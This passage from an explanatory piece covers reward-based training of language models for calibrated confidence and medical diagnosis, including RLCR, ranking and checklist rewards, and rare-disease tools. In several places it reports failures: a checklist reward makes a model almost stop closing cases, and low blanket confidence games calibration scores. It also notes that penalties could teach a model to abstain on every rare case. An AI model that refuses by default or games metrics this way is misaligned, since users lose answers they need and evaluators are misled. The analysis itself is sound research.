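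For example, when asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the RLCR model gave a wrong name with 25% confidence, and its analysis included the point that the person was not well known in the field. The model trained only for correctness gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence.

RLCR improved discrimination less on these questions, raising the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.60. On TriviaQA, where the model answered 61% of questions correctly, the AUROC was 0.73 and the ECE was only 0.06.

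RLCR may also have made the model too doubtful on easy questions. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time but had an ECE of 0.30, and most of that error must be underconfidence. If all of it is, the model's average confidence was about 61%, and confidence fell by only 15 points between CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA while accuracy fell by 79. That is a slope of 0.19, close to the 0.16 for the internists in Meyer's experiment. The correctness-only model had a slope of about zero, so RLCR did help the model adjust its confidence to difficulty, but much of the improvement came from lowering confidence on easy and hard questions alike.

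A model can get a good calibration score on obscure facts just by assigning low confidence to most answers. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge whether each answer was right. One version had a low ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA, but 0.42 on CommonsenseQA, where 91% of the answers were right. It seems to have assigned low confidence to most answers, which suited SimpleQA because it is the harder test.

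Training material also affects calibration. RLCR had an expected calibration error of 0.54 on SimpleQA when trained on math, compared with 0.34 when trained on factual questions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report better transfer from math in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their 4-billion-parameter model matched the calibration of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA, despite being much less accurate. This suggests that calibration can improve without more knowledge, but matching leading models is a modest achievement if they are badly overconfident on such questions.

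These rewards can only make a model less confident in its guesses or more likely to abstain. Like prompts, they can't supply facts that the model never learned.

### Rewards for differentials and checklists

A forced differential becomes a training signal if the reward depends on where the correct diagnosis appears in a ranked list. One simple version gives 1 point if it is first, half a point if it is second, a third of a point if it is third, and so on:

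average reward = p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + …

where p₁ is the chance that the first diagnosis is right, p₂ the chance that the second is, and so on. The model earns most by listing the likeliest diseases in order. Unlike a reward for the first diagnosis alone, this gives the model a reason to include a rare disease that is possible but unlikely.

However, the ranking reward doesn't teach calibration, because the same list is best whether the first disease has a 90% or a 30% chance of being right. One solution could be to have the model assign a probability to each disease and apply the squared-error reward to each probability.

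Those probabilities should add up to no more than 100% when only one diagnosis can be right. Damani and colleagues checked this by sampling many answers to each question and adding up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. With RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on familiar questions. On unfamiliar questions they often exceeded 100%, though by less than after correctness-only training.

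A checklist can serve as a reward if an AI judge marks each answer against it. In medicine, the items might include naming an alternative diagnosis or stating what information is missing. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested such a reward on premature closure, mostly outside medicine. Its 731 cases came from aircraft, rail and ship accidents, chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. A model requested evidence over several turns, then either closed the case with a conclusion or left it open and named what was missing.

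The researchers first fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on example investigations, then trained it further with one of three rewards. The main test had 64 cases, and in 41 of them the official report did not establish a cause.

| Training | Closed when it should | Left open when it should |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 19% |
| Example investigations | 45% | 94% |
| Examples, then a reward for the decision and the checklist | 17% | 96% |
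| Examples, then the checklist counted only if the decision was right | 57% | 89% |
| Examples, then a reward for the decision alone | 81% | 85% |

The checklist reward made the model so cautious that it almost stopped closing cases. Bi and colleagues think this happened because the checklist still ranked the answers when every attempt at a case was wrong. A cautious wrong answer could then score higher than a bold one, which pushed the model toward caution in general.

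The decision-only reward worked best on this measure. It made the model better at deciding when to close a case but worse at two practices that medical checklists are meant to encourage. Bi and colleagues removed the evidence behind each conclusion and compared the results with removing the same amount of other evidence. After training on examples alone, the model's closure rate was 26 points lower when the key evidence was removed. After the decision-only reward, the difference was 16 points. The share of answers that addressed alternative explanations also fell, from 38% to 17%.

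The model may also have relied partly on where a case came from. Aviation and vehicle cases usually ended without an identified cause, while most of the others had one. A rule based only on the source did as well on the test as the best trained version. When Bi and colleagues compared cases from the same source, that version still averaged 74% across cases with and without a cause, where the rule would score 50%, so it had learned something from the evidence. A separate test on unfamiliar subjects included twenty medical cases, but no model was clearly better than chance within any one subject.

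### Training on rare diseases

*RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether a patient might have any rare disease, a question that comes before diagnosis. The study collected 158,666 cases, about a quarter of them rare. Ten language models rated each patient's risk from the history and physical examination. A statistical model combined their ratings into one calibrated estimate, and a small language model learned to reproduce it through supervised training, rather than being rewarded for correct answers.

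RareAlert separated rare cases from common ones with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.905 for GPT-5. At the chosen threshold, it correctly identified 77.8% of the rare cases and 93.5% of the common ones. This AUROC measures how well the risk rating identifies rare cases, not how well a model's confidence indicates when the model is wrong.

The high share of rare cases in the test makes the alerts look more reliable than they would be in a clinic. About 82% of flagged patients in the test had a rare disease. If 5% of all patients had one, the same error rates would make only about 39% of alerts correct. The risk estimates would also be too high. If an estimate of 50% was accurate when a quarter of patients had a rare disease, the true risk would be about 14% when 5% did.

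Chen and colleagues looked for rare diseases in published case reports and took many other cases from hospital records. If the two kinds of text still differed after processing, the model could have learned to recognize a case report instead of a rare disease.

A successor, *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also trains for the diagnosis. Several models together proposed an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per patient, and *RareLens* trained a system to combine them into one ranked list. The system ranked the correct disease first in 65.5% of cases at the first visit, compared with 57.1% for GPT-5. With test results added, the figures were 88.4% and 81.0%. These gains in accuracy show that training a system to combine and rank diagnoses can help with rare diseases, but not that it makes a model's confidence more reliable.

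### The small weight of rare cases

Rewards for accurate confidence could help with rare diseases, but an ordinary training set gives them little weight. Suppose 1% of the training cases are rare and the model is 45 points overconfident on all of them. Correcting this completely would reduce the average squared error by

0.01 × 0.45² ≈ 0.002

Correcting a 5-point error on the other 99% would reduce the average score slightly more, by about 0.0025. A developer watching that score could easily miss a dangerous failure on rare cases, or choose a version of the model in which the failure is worse.

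The reward still favors honest confidence on rare cases, and a model that could recognize them would learn it with enough training. But training is limited and the same parameters handle common and rare cases, so changes that suit the common ones can outweigh those that suit the rare ones. Counting each rare case ten times would raise the possible gain from 0.002 to about 0.019. Reporting calibration separately for rare cases would reveal the problem without changing the training, provided the test includes enough of them. A test of 1,000 cases with ten rare ones would give a very rough estimate.

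Giving rare cases extra weight can also distort confidence when they look like common ones. In the earlier example, 100 patients have identical symptoms, but 95 have indigestion and five are having a heart attack. If each heart attack counts ten times in training, the model gets the highest reward when its confidence in indigestion is about 66%, although the true figure is 95%. A hospital might want more tests for these patients, but it could lower the threshold for testing and keep the probability accurate.

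Weighting cases by something visible in the record, such as an unusual combination of findings, avoids this distortion. Patients with the same record then count equally, whatever disease they turn out to have.

Penalties for wrong answers can also teach a model to stop attempting diagnoses it seldom gets right. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed 4.6% of ultra-rare cases correctly. With a threshold of 50%, answering all of them would earn an average of −0.91 points per case, while abstaining would earn zero. Unless the model could already identify some of its correct answers, training would teach it to abstain on every such patient. That would be safer than confident errors, but the model would get no practice at making these diagnoses. Developers could reduce this risk by training the model to diagnose rare diseases first, or by asking for a low-confidence suggestion instead of allowing it to abstain.
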